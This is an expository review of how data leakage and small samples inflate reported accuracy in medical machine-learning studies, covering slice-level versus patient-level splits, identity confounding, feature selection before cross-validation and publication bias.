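*How You Split Matters* (Rumala, 2023) compared random and patient-level splits for the same three diagnoses, using a three-dimensional network and scans from 111 ADNI participants. It used two types of MRI, T1-weighted and T2-weighted, which show the same tissues with different contrast. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Experiment | Scans split at random | Split by patient | Gap (points) |
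|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues, one slice per scan | 83.7 | 51.7 | 32.0 |
| Fung and colleagues, whole scans | 84.4 | 52.4 | 32.0 |
| Rumala, T1-weighted scans | 97.3 | 67.1 | 30.2 |
| Rumala, T2-weighted scans | 93.3 | 61.6 | 31.8 |

These gaps are about as large as those for OASIS and ADNI slices in the experiment by Yagis and colleagues. The patient-level accuracy of 52% for a choice between three diagnoses is also only about 10 percentage points higher than a model would get by diagnosing mild cognitive impairment every time. That diagnosis was correct for 279 of the 657 test scans, or 42%.

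Splitting by visit history gave an accuracy of 81.2% with single slices and 82.9% with whole scans. This split has a legitimate use, since a clinic that follows a patient for years has the earlier scans. But the clinic also has the earlier diagnoses, which rarely change. Fung and colleagues counted only 152 changes in the whole data set, and only 52 of the 657 people had a diagnosis that changed at the last visit. If everyone had at least one earlier visit, repeating the previous diagnosis without looking at the new scan would have been right for the other 605 people, or 92%, which is higher than either network's accuracy.

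The team also tested a network on just those 52 people, and its accuracy fell to about 54%. They take this as a sign that it was repeating what it had learned about each person's brain. But a network that did only that would have got nearly all of the 52 wrong. This one was about as accurate on them as on people who were not in its training data, although with so few people the margin of error is 14 points. It probably combined what it had learned about each person with some weak evidence of disease.

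Rumala tested a further source of leakage. To get more training data, she made flipped and slightly rotated copies of the scans, a common technique called augmentation. Making the copies before splitting the data can put versions of the same scan in both the training and test sets. This "late split" gave 81.3% on T1-weighted scans and 88.9% on T2-weighted ones, both well above the patient-level scores.

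She then tested the T1-weighted networks on 90 scans from 26 other people, with equal numbers for each diagnosis, so guessing would give 33%. The networks trained under the patient-level split reached 42%, compared with 39% for the random split and 40% for the late split. As in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the choice of split made little difference to performance on new people, even though the cross-validation scores had differed by up to 30 points.

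But the patient-level networks also fell 25 points, from 67% to 42%. Keeping each person's slices on one side of the split was evidently not enough to make the cross-validation score a reliable predictor of performance on this group. Some of the drop may be chance, because the margin of error with 26 people can be as large as 19 points.

Repeat visits sometimes produce a smaller gap. Wen and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Bäckström and colleagues, who used a three-dimensional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Dividing the repeat scans by image instead of by person raised the accuracy by 8 points, from about 90% to about 99%. The gap could not have been much larger than 10 points, because the network was already about 90% accurate when the scans were divided by person.

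### Forty people, and 366

Two experiments published in 2026 compared slice-level and patient-level splits on very different numbers of images. Both tested on few people.

*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity*, which used functional scans from 40 people, also split the images at random. A functional scan captures the same slices repeatedly, so this put nearly identical images of one brain in both the training and test data. All four networks scored about 99% or more. With a single patient-level split, they scored between 58.4% (VGG19) and 67.2% (MobileNet), 32 to 42 points lower.

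The paper's abstract gives the patient-level result as 60% to 81%, where 81% is the hand-picked best case. Even in that case, MobileNet scored about 18 points lower than it did at the slice level, so there is little doubt that the slice-level score was far too high.

The size of the overestimate is uncertain, because the researcher ran no cross-validation and each test set contained only four people. The same four networks scored 75% to 84% on the validation set, which also contained four people. Those scores are 16 to 19 points higher than the ones on the test set. Part of the difference may arise because the researcher used the validation scores to decide when to stop training, but the rest could easily be due to the sets containing different people.

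Sifat and colleagues used far more images: the Kaggle version of OASIS-1, which has 86,437 slices from 366 people. They got 99.19% accuracy with a slice-level split. When they split the data by person instead, with 70% of the people in training, 15% in validation and 15% in the test set, accuracy fell by about 20 points to 79.25%.

This gap is smaller than most of those on balanced cohorts, but the leakage was not necessarily milder. Labeling everyone non-demented scores 78% in this cohort, so even a network that had learned nothing could have shown a gap of only about 21 points. Also, the patient-level figure is calculated over people and the slice-level figure probably over slices, and the patient-level figure comes from a single split.

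### A smaller gap for brain tumours

Li and Oluwadare controlled the comparison more tightly than the other teams. Their networks classified three types of brain tumour. For the patient-level split, they used the five folds that came with the data set. They then built five slice-level folds with the same number of slices of each tumour type as the originals, so neither the size of the test sets nor the mix of tumours could explain a difference in results. Each slice was tested once under each split. In the slice-level folds, 224 of the 233 patients had slices in more than one fold.

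In the table, the figure for the patient-level split comes before the arrow and the figure for the slice-level split after it.

| Network | Balanced accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Slices misclassified | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9 → 98.2 | 4.3 | 164 → 45 | 3.2 → 0.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5 → 97.1 | 4.6 | 196 → 72 | 3.8 → 0.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5 → 96.7 | 4.2 | 192 → 81 | 3.2 → 0.8 |
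| DenseNet121 | 94.6 → 97.7 | 3.2 | 143 → 54 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

The gap of three to five points is much smaller than the 30 points for Alzheimer's disease, but it is large relative to the networks' error rates. The networks already classified more than 92% of the slices from new patients correctly, which left little room for a higher score. The slice-level split lowered the measured error rate by between 58% and 73%. Someone who relied on it would expect ResNet50 to misclassify about one slice in 68, when the rate for new patients was about one in 19.

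When Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with three new ways of drawing the folds and two new sets of random starting values, the gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points. In the original runs, DenseNet121 ranked first under the patient-level split and ResNet50 ranked first under the slice-level split. This reversal did not recur in any of the repetitions, so it was probably chance and is weak evidence that leakage leads researchers to choose the wrong network.

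The data set may cover only 209 people rather than 233, because some patient identifiers differ only in a final letter and could belong to the same person. If they do, the patient-level split also leaked a little, and the true gap between the two splits is larger. When the researchers left out the 734 slices from possible duplicate patients spread over several folds, the gap for ResNet50 rose from 4.3 to 5.0 points. This is weak evidence, because those slices all showed the same type of tumour, so leaving them out also changed the mix of tumour types.

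Even with matched folds, the two versions had different slices in training and in each test fold. Slices from one person also share a scanner and a tumour position as well as a brain. Li and Oluwadare therefore say that the gap does not measure the effect of patient identity alone.

The last column of the table covers calibration, which is how closely a network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. If a network is 90% confident about each of 100 slices, it should be right on about 90 of them. The researchers sorted the slices into 15 groups by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. For ResNet50, this average was 3.2 points under the patient-level split and 0.3 under the slice-level split. The 95% interval for the reduction is 1.3 to 4.6 points.

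They also calculated the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer for each slice, then averages the sums over all slices. A perfect score is zero. The score fell from 0.088 to 0.022 for ResNet50, and by more than half for every network.

A slice-level split can therefore make a network's predictions look more accurate and its probabilities more reliable than they will be for new patients. This is a problem when a hospital uses those probabilities to decide which scans a radiologist should check again. If the hospital sets the cut-off using results from a slice-level split, it will send too few doubtful cases for a second look.

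## Experiments on what the network recognises: the disease or the person

Networks score higher when the same people appear in the training and test data, but the higher score alone does not show what they have learned. The usual explanation is identity confounding, in which the network recognises the person and returns the diagnosis it saw for that person in training. Researchers have tested this by removing the disease from the problem and measuring how much of the accuracy remains.

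### How recognising a person turns into a diagnosis

People can be identified from the anatomy of their brains. *Identification of individual subjects based on neuroanatomical measures obtained 7 years earlier* describes earlier work that identified people well from only 11 measurements, such as total brain volume, and almost perfectly from a larger set. In *Brain functional connectivity and anatomical features*, researchers matched the first and follow-up scans of 66 young people almost without error, using features such as the thickness and folding of the brain's outer layer. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) reports that even simple image comparison matched scans almost perfectly with the skull removed from the images, across different scanners and in people whose cognition had declined. Scans also contain traces of the scanning session, and *Data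 Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* lists the scanner, noise patterns, head position and motion among them.

In training, all of a person's slices have the same diagnosis, so a pattern that picks out that person reduces the training error just as well as a sign of disease does. When another slice of the same brain is in the test set, it contains the same pattern, and the network gives it the same diagnosis. This can happen without any explicit record of who each person is, because the network only has to give similar images similar answers.

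Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate the problem with four people and one measurement, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A rule that calls the two slowest walkers ill gets two of the four right. But if each person contributes ten recordings and nine of them are in the training data, a model can label the tenth by matching its speed to the other nine. Every training recording at 0.4 metres per second, for example, comes from a healthy person, so the model labels the tenth recording at that speed healthy. This works for all four people, so the accuracy is 100%.

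Under a slice-level split, a test slice almost always has siblings (other slices from the same person) in the training data. Hon and Khan (2017), in *Towards Alzheimer's Disease Classification through Transfer Learning*, took 32 slices from each of 200 people and used 80% of the 6,400 images for training. (Their 96.25% accuracy came from Inception V4. Yagis and colleagues attribute it in a table to the pretrained VGG16, which reached 92.3%.) Each of a test slice's 31 siblings has about a 20% chance of also being in the test set, so the chance that all 31 are there is about 0.2³¹, or 2 × 10⁻²². On average, about 25 are in training. With the eight slices per person that Yagis and colleagues used, about one test slice in 78,000 would have no sibling in training.

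*A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* directly checks 960 test slices for close matches in the training set. After the researchers shrank all the images to 32 by 32 pixels, 91% of the test slices had a training slice with a similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same pattern of brightness. But slices of different people can also look alike at that size, and the data didn't include identities, so we can't tell how many of these matches were between slices of the same person.

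### Diagnoses assigned at random

Yagis and colleagues ran the most decisive test. They randomly gave each of the 200 OASIS participants a made-up diagnosis, applied it to all eight of that person's slices, and trained the same three networks again. Nothing in the scans could predict a new person's made-up diagnosis, so the true accuracy was 50%. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Real diagnoses, split by slice | Random diagnoses, split by slice | Random diagnoses, split by patient |
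|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, last layers retrained | 94.2 | 95.9 | 53.4 |
| VGG16, all layers retrained | 97.0 | 94.8 | 49.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.0 | 93.7 | 50.8 |

The patient-level scores are within the margin of error of guessing. Under the slice-level split, the networks scored 94% to 96%, and one version of VGG16 did slightly better on the made-up diagnoses than on the real ones. These high scores were possible only because all slices from the same person had the same label. If the team had drawn a new label for every slice, other slices from the same person would not have helped the networks predict a test slice's label, and accuracy would have stayed near 50% under both splits.

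Recognising people is therefore enough to score about 95%. A network trained on real diagnoses may also learn some signs of the disease, but a score of 95% under a slice-level split is not evidence that it has.

To see whether networks recognised the disease or the person, Rumala compared heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the network's answer. On correctly classified Alzheimer's scans, the heat maps had more coloured areas outside the brain when the network was trained under a random split than under a patient-level split. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a few example images, and on misclassified scans the coloured areas extended into the background under every split.

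### A classifier trained only to name people

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, trained a classifier to recognise individual people and then checked whether it could diagnose depression. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their data came from 33 people with major depression and 30 healthy people. They cut the recordings into 8,267 two-second segments and calculated the signal strength in five frequency bands at each electrode.

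The classifier learned to identify the person from a segment, without any diagnoses in its training data. The team then replaced each predicted name with that person's diagnosis. After they combined the segments from each person, the AUC for depression was 1.000, a perfect separation of patients from healthy people.

A classifier trained on the diagnoses themselves also reached 1.000 when segments from the same person appeared on both sides of the split. That score therefore doesn't show whether the classifier had learned signs of depression or had learned to recognise individuals. When the team split by person, the AUC was still 0.959, so the recordings contained something that separated the two groups. The leaky score was also misleadingly stable. Measured per segment, its standard deviation over ten repeats was 0.0004, compared with 0.045 for the split by person.

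People can still be identified from EEG recordings made months apart. In another data set, with 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in the EEG measurements and differences between sessions for only 2%. A classifier trained on the first day still identified people in the last session with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 7% for guessing.

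### A permutation test for identity confounding

Yagis and colleagues report a single random assignment of diagnoses, which could have been unusually easy or hard to learn. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, turned the same idea into a statistical test that uses many assignments.

The researchers first divide the recordings at random into training and test sets, so that the same people are in both. They then shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of a person's recordings get the same diagnosis. They train a classifier on the shuffled diagnoses and calculate its AUC on the test recordings. Repeating the shuffling and training 1,000 times gives the range of AUCs that a classifier can get without any information about the disease. If these AUCs centre on 0.5, the classifier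 gains nothing from recognising people. The further above 0.5 they are, the stronger the identity confounding.

The score of the classifier trained on the real diagnoses can then be compared with this range. The share of shuffles that score at least as high is a p-value for testing whether the classifier has learned anything about the disease beyond recognising individual patients.

The team applied the test to smartphone recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled diagnoses gave AUCs centred on 0.95. The real AUC fell in the middle of this range, so the classifier had learned little or nothing about the disease. With data on how fast and regularly 22 people tapped the screen, the real AUC was in the upper tail of the shuffled results, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about Parkinson's as well.

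The scores from shuffled diagnoses were lower in larger groups, which had up to 240 people for voice. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But the larger groups also included people with as few as ten recordings, while everyone in the smallest group had at least 100, so the classifier may have had less material to learn each voice from.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the test to movement data and again found scores above chance even when the diagnoses were shuffled. A classifier trained to identify individual children was right every time.

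The test only works if each person keeps one diagnosis, and it is slow for deep learning. Yagis and colleagues needed about 34 hours to train one version of VGG16 on 200 people, so 1,000 shuffles would take almost four years on the same computer. A patient-level split is much faster and removes identity confounding.

### Adding siblings to the training data

Experiments with random diagnoses show what a network can do with a patient's identity, but they don't measure how much identity contributes when the diagnoses are real. Li and Oluwadare tried to measure this for brain tumours by keeping the test slices fixed and changing only the training data. They added either other slices from the test patients or, as a control, the same number of slices from different patients with the same type of tumour. They used two networks, two test folds and two sets of random starting values, and varied the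 share of eligible test patients who also had slices in the training data from 25% to 100%. Including a baseline with no training slices from test patients, this took 72 training runs.

When all eligible patients had siblings in training, balanced accuracy in one fold was 5.9 points higher than in the control version for ResNet50 (95% interval 2.6 to 10.4) and 4.5 points higher for DenseNet121 (0.7 to 9.3). In the other fold, the differences were 0.2 and 1.9 points, and both intervals included zero. The effect did not grow steadily with the share of patients who had siblings in training.

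The researchers planned five tests and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when several tests are run, because one of them can easily look significant by chance. Only the result for ResNet50 in the first fold remained significant. Siblings probably help, since all 16 exploratory estimates at the various exposure levels were positive, but these estimates overlap and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

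Even a clear effect would not have proved that the networks recognised patients, because slices from the same patient also share the tumour and usually the scanner. When the researchers blanked out the tumour, the networks still had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 93%. With only the tumour visible, it fell to between 36% and 48%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The surroundings may reveal the tumour's location or the scanner, although a network can also fail on masked images because they look unlike its training data. Whether a network recognises the patient's brain or the particular tumour hardly matters for a clinical claim, because both are unfamiliar in a new patient.

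### Why the gap differs between diseases

None of these experiments compared tumours, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease under the same conditions, so any explanation of the different gaps is an inference. A simple model accounts for most of the difference. Let a be the accuracy on new people, and suppose that recognising the person rescues a share i of the slices the network would otherwise get wrong. The gap between the two splits is then

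gap = i · (1 − a).

For tumours, i was 58% to 73%, but the networks misclassified only about 5% to 6% of slices from new patients, so the gap was small. In the PPMI cohort, i was 88% to 93%, and the networks misclassified about half of the slices from new people. Leakage was somewhat more effective for Parkinson's disease, but the main difference is that there were far more errors for it to remove. A tumour is usually visible in the slice, whereas the networks learned nothing useful about early Parkinson's disease from the PPMI scans.

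*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) provides better-controlled support, because it applied the same leak to different tasks in one cohort of young people. The researchers predicted age, reasoning ability and attention problems from functional MRI, and duplicated 20% of the participants so that copies could be in both training and test data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values.

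| Task | Without leakage | Increase with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.28 |

The increase was seven times as large for attention problems as for age. But as a share of the distance to a perfect correlation of 1, the increases were similar: 20% for both age and reasoning, and 28% for attention problems.

The share i also depends on the model. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, splitting by person lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 90.0% to 65.6%, while the accuracy of a convolutional network fell only from 75.2% to 72.7%. A small gap can therefore mean either that the task is easy or that the model is poor at recognising people.

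### The dispute over splitting by person

Saeb and colleagues argue that a model should be tested in the way doctors will use it. If it is to diagnose new patients, nobody in the test data should also be in the training data. They supported this with a simulation, in which they knew the size of the disease effect and could generate new people to measure the true error. Splitting the data by person gave an estimate close to the true error, while splitting recordings at random gave one that was far too low. The difference was largest with few people.

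Max Little, a reviewer of their paper, objected in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). If each person's recordings are independent draws from that person's own distribution, a random split gives the training and test sets the same mixture of distributions, as the theory of cross-validation requires. A split by person does not, because the training data don't include the test person's distribution. The model may then underfit, missing part of the pattern that links the measurements to the disease, which makes the estimated error too high. Little pointed to a set of Parkinson's voice recordings in which one measurement had a different distribution for each person.

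This argument holds for future recordings of the same people. But the distribution of a clinic's next patient is also missing from the training data, so the model will face the mismatch that Little criticises when it is used. Saeb and colleagues replied that a random split would let a program diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length.

The later experiments also suggest that underfitting is not the main explanation. With made-up diagnoses, there was no disease pattern for a network to miss, yet the slice-level split still gave 94% to 96% accuracy. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of underfitting when they split by person, but concluded that it could not explain the gap on its own and that adding more people would reduce it.

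Little was right that splitting by person doesn't remove other confounds. In his example, all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, much as in the Kaggle version of OASIS-1. Because the researchers split the data correctly, everyone might trust a model that detects only age. Scanner differences between merged collections can cause the same problem.

Saeb and colleagues conceded that splitting by person also fails to prevent the selection bias that arises when researchers tune a model on the test data. For splits by person, *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) addresses this bias with a permutation test that repeats all tuning and model selection for each set of shuffled diagnoses. A result that passes this test is less likely to be an artefact of tuning and model selection.

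### When testing on known people is legitimate

Some models are meant for people whose earlier data are available, for instance to predict how a patient's illness will develop. Gaël Varoquaux, the paper's other reviewer, wrote in the same exchange that researchers should train these models on a person's earlier measurements and test them on later ones, instead of leaving out whole people. A random split is still wrong, because the training data would include measurements taken after the ones used for testing. The model should also do better than repeating the patient's last diagnosis, as with the repeat visits in ADNI.

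Training on a person's own data can bring a real benefit. Saeb and colleagues also used phone sensors to distinguish six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. With only two people, the error was 27% when they split the recordings by person and 2% when they split them at random. Everyone performed every activity, so recognising the person could not reveal the activity, and much of the difference probably came from learning how each person moves. A phone app could legitimately be trained this way if the owner first recorded some labelled examples. But the random split also divided recordings made seconds apart between the training and test sets, so a test on a later day would give a more realistic error.

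A slice-level split of a single scan has no such use, because a clinic that already knew the diagnosis for 25 slices of a patient's brain would not need a program to supply it for the other seven.

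## Experiments that vary the number of patients

Published studies of brain disorders tend to report lower accuracy when they include more people, even though training on more people should make a classifier more accurate. In 2018, 49 teams competed to identify depression from the MRI scans of 2,240 people and reached accuracies of 60% to 65% on a large separate test set. Smaller studies of the same question had reported 80% or more. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median of 80 participants, and found a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. The link is much weaker for Parkinson's disease. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.22 across 209 studies and warns that small and large studies also differ in their data and in the difficulty of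 the task.

Identity leakage may be part of the reason. When Yagis and colleagues cut a cohort from 200 people to 34, their slice-level scores stayed the same or rose. But small samples can also give very high accuracies even when nobody is in both the training and test data. Several teams have drawn small samples from large cohorts, or simulated them, to study how this happens.

### Small samples drawn from 1,868 people

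The most direct experiment comes from Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. They used the scans from the 2018 competition, which came from two German studies, and left out some patients at random to get 934 people with depression and 934 healthy controls. They measured the grey matter in 58,255 voxels of each brain. Their classifier, a linear support vector machine, made each diagnosis by comparing a weighted sum of these measurements with a cut-off. It was right 61% of the time on the full data set.

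To imitate small studies, the team then drew 1,000 samples at each size from 4 to 150, each with equal numbers of patients and controls. They tested each sample by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on everyone but one person, tests it on that person and repeats this for every person.

Two further experiments varied the training set and the test set separately. In one, the team varied the number of training people and always tested on 300. In the other, they trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and varied only the test set, which they drew from a pool of 300. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

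| What varied | People | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample, leave-one-out | 20 | 10 | 95 | 15 |
| Whole sample, leave-one-out | 100 | 35 | 81 | 6 |
| Training set only | 20 | 32 | 69 | 7.1 |
| Training set only | 100 | 51 | 70 | 3.0 |
| Test set only | 20 | 35 | 95 | 10 |
| Test set only | 100 | 51 | 79 | 4 |

(The paper's abstract gives 75% instead of 81% as the highest leave-one-out result for 100 people.)

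No classifier trained on 20 or 100 people scored above 70% when tested on 300 people. When the same classifier was tested on different sets of 20 people, its scores ranged from 35% to 95%. Small training sets therefore made poor results more likely, but the very high scores came from small test sets.

This scatter is close to what the binomial formula predicts. For an accuracy of 61%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 10.9 points with 20 test subjects and 4.9 points with 100. The observed 4 points is slightly lower because the samples of 100 were drawn from a pool of only 300 and overlapped heavily. Results from separate studies of 100 people would vary a little more.

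Flint and colleagues also report that accuracy was 70% or more in 30% of the 20-person test sets and 13% of the 100-person test sets. A mean of 61% and a standard deviation of 4 points would give about 2% for the 100-person sets, not 13%, probably because the pool of 300 was somewhat easier to classify than the cohort as a whole.

The team found the same pattern with 48 other ways of analysing the scans, and with a dummy classifier that guessed without using the scans. But the errors went in both directions, with accuracies as low as 10% in the same distribution as those of 95%. Random error therefore explains why the results of small studies differ, but not why their reported accuracies are higher on average.

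### The margin of error at 100 people

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured how far a cross-validated accuracy typically falls from the true one. He simulated two groups of cases that a linear classifier could tell apart 75% of the time, cross-validated the classifier on samples of different sizes, and compared each estimate with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Together with results on real brain images, the simulations led him to these rules of thumb:

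| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (points) | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

About 5% of estimates are too high by more than this, and about 5% are too low by more than this, so a 95% range would be wider. The 642 brain-imaging studies he compiled had a median sample size of 89.

To check whether unstable training caused the errors, Varoquaux replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule, which he could work out because he had generated the data. The errors hardly changed, so they came from the choice of test cases, as in the depression experiment.

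The spread between folds did little to reveal this. When he split 100 cases at random 50 times, the usual standard error gave a margin of ±2.0 points, but the actual margin was ±8.1. Researchers often make the mistake of relying on this standard error when they compare models, according to *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (2026).

Repeated splitting still makes the estimate more precise, because it tests more of the available people than a single split does. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured this benefit for deep networks on image patches of lymph-node tissue and on written reviews. Each split set aside 20% of the data for testing. After 20 splits, the average score was as precise as one from a single test set up to about 11 times as large. The gain can exceed five, even though five test sets of 20%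 are enough to cover all the data, because networks trained on different splits make different mistakes on the same cases, and these partly cancel out.

For simple models the gain was only fourfold or fivefold. Varoquaux found a similar gain in a simulation, where 50 splits of 100 cases were about as precise as a single test on 77 independent cases, roughly four times the 20 in each test set. The larger gain for deep networks applies to the average score of a training method and doesn't account for how much the true accuracy varies from one trained network to the next.

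### How publication turns noise into optimism

If high accuracies are more likely to be published than low ones, published accuracies will be too high on average, even when the errors are symmetric. Suppose many teams test the same classifier, which has a true accuracy of 61%, and journals accept only accuracies significantly better than a coin toss (one-sided p < 0.05). The binomial distribution then gives the following results.

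| People tested | Lowest accuracy accepted | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 15% | 78% |
| 100 | 59% | 70% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | nearly all | 61% |

The average published accuracy falls by 17 points as the studies include more people, although the classifier never changes and no team makes a mistake. In a study of 20 people, a team that measured the classifier's true accuracy, about 61%, could not publish the result.

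*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, a 2026 study of electrical brain recordings, compared children with and without various diagnoses in small samples drawn from a larger data set. With 30 people, a real difference had about a 10% chance of reaching statistical significance. Of the measurements that did reach it, 98.6% showed a difference more than five times as large as in the full data. Most real effects were too small to reach significance in 30 people unless chance exaggerated them.

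Researchers can also select among their own results before a journal sees them. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every second session so that the true accuracy was 50%. He tried almost 50 common analysis methods. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With four sessions, the best reached 71%, so a researcher who reported only that method would have seemed to find a strong effect where there was none.

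It is hard to say how much of the decline in published accuracies comes from selection, because unpublished results are difficult to count. Small studies may also have an easier task, since they often recruit similar patients at a single clinic and scan them on one machine, while large studies combine several sites and a wider range of patients. Flint and colleagues could rule this out for their own experiment, because they drew their small samples at random from one cohort, but not for the published studies. Varoquaux cites an autism study in which combining data from many sites improved predictions, which is some evidence against this explanation.

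### Testing on the people used for fitting

Some practices inflate results even if every study is published. The simplest is to measure how well a model fits the same people it was fitted to. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, examined this with 3,401 scans of people with and without depression. They related body mass index to the amount of grey matter at each point in the brain, and did not try to diagnose anyone. They calculated R², here the share of the remaining variation that body mass index accounts for after adjusting for age, sex, head size and scanner.

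In the full cohort, the largest R² anywhere in the brain was 0.036. The team then drew 500 random samples at each of 18 sizes. With 25 people, the R² at that point averaged 0.091 and reached about 0.53. The highest value at any of the five points the team examined was 0.734, although the paper's abstract gives 0.535 as the maximum in small samples. At a point where body mass index had no association with grey matter, the average was 0.056 and the maximum was 0.429.

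R² behaves differently from accuracy because a model can't have a negative R² on the data used to fit it. The underlying correlation at the strongest point was −0.19, and estimates from samples of 25 ranged from −0.73 to +0.60. Squaring these estimates makes errors in either direction look like strong effects. The model had nine coefficients, so with 25 people and no real association, standard theory predicts an average R² of 1/(25 − 9 + 1) = 0.059, close to the 0.056 observed.

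Cross-validation exposed most of these false effects. The team fitted the model to four fifths of each sample and calculated R² on the remaining fifth. A negative R² there means that body mass index made the predictions worse. In small samples, R² was mostly negative. It became reliably positive at about 100 people for the strongest association and 400 people for one with an R² of 0.005, and it never did so where there was no association. A few small samples still gave high values by chance, and in most small samples a real effect looked the same as no effect. Researchers can therefore use cross-validation to detect that a sample is too small, but they still need more people to solve the problem.

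### Choosing features before the split

Cross-validation gives this protection only if the test people's data are not used to build the model. Vabalas and colleagues ran simulations on random noise, where an unbiased test should average 50% accuracy. They simulated samples of 20 to 1,000 people, each with 50 measurements, or features. They kept the ten features that best separated the two groups (feature selection), then tuned the classifier's settings. They carried out these two steps either on everyone's data or on the training data only.

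| Scheme | Data used for feature selection | Data used for tuning | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single training/test split | Training | Training | About 50% |
| Nested cross-validation | Training | Training | About 50% |
| Partly nested | Training | Everyone | About 50% or slightly above |
| Partly nested | Everyone | Training | Clearly above 50% at every size |
| What the paper calls "K-fold" | Everyone | Everyone | Clearly above 50%, even with 1,000 people |

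Selecting features outside the folds caused most of the bias. Among 50 random measurements, a few will differ between patients and controls by chance. If researchers select from the whole sample, they pick measurements that happen to differ in the test people too, and the classifier then appears to predict those people's diagnoses. Chance differences are larger in small samples, so the bias is also larger. This could produce the decline in reported accuracies as samples grow, even without selective publication.

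These classifiers relied heavily on feature selection, and Vabalas and colleagues note that tuning could matter more for models that don't. A convolutional network usually has no separate selection step because it learns its filters during training. But a researcher who compares patients with controls in the whole cohort, and then trains a network only on the slices that differ most, makes the same mistake. Choosing slices by a rule that doesn't use the diagnosis, such as the entropy rule of Yagis and colleagues, avoids it.

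The mistake is still common. The 2026 review *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* found that studies often selected features on the full data set, and that most included fewer than 100 people. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe a 2017 paper on predicting suicidal thoughts in young people. When other researchers removed the leak from its feature selection, the model had no predictive power. The paper had 254 citations and has since been retracted.

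### Which leaks matter most

Rosenblatt and colleagues compared this leak with their duplicated participants and three other leaks, using the same functional MRI scans of several hundred young people. They described each brain by the strength of the 35,778 connections between pairs of 268 regions, and kept the most useful 5% of connections for the model. The first row of the table gives the correlation between predicted and true values without leakage, and the other rows give the change caused by each leak.

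| Leak | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Feature selection on everyone | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives in both training and test data | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Correction for scanning site on everyone | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Adjustment for other variables on everyone | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

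Selecting features using all participants, including those in the test set, made a model with no ability to predict attention problems look moderately good. The other leaks, except for duplicated participants, had little effect or lowered the score, although leakage between relatives mattered more in a sample of only twins. Correcting for site could also matter much more if, for example, all the patients came from one hospital and all the controls from another.

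The team repeated the comparison with samples of 100 to 400 people from four cohorts. Small samples made the effect of a leak less predictable. When relatives were in both the training and test data, the correlation for reasoning in the largest cohort changed by between −0.34 and +0.25 with 100 people, and by between −0.12 and +0.13 with 400.

Much of that variation came from how people happened to be divided into folds. When the researchers took the median of ten repeated cross-validations with 400 people, the effect of relatives shrank to between −0.02 and +0.04, but the bias from feature selection stayed between +0.17 and +0.67. Selecting features on everyone's data did the least harm in the largest cohort, with nearly 8,000 children, probably because with so many people the same connections stand out whichever part of the data is used.

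### Do deep networks behave the same way?

Most of these experiments used simple models, and their results only partly apply to deep networks. The error from a small test set does apply, because it depends on the number of people tested and not on how the classifier works. Leakage may be worse in deep networks, and Rosenblatt and colleagues expect neural networks to be more susceptible because they can memorise their training data.

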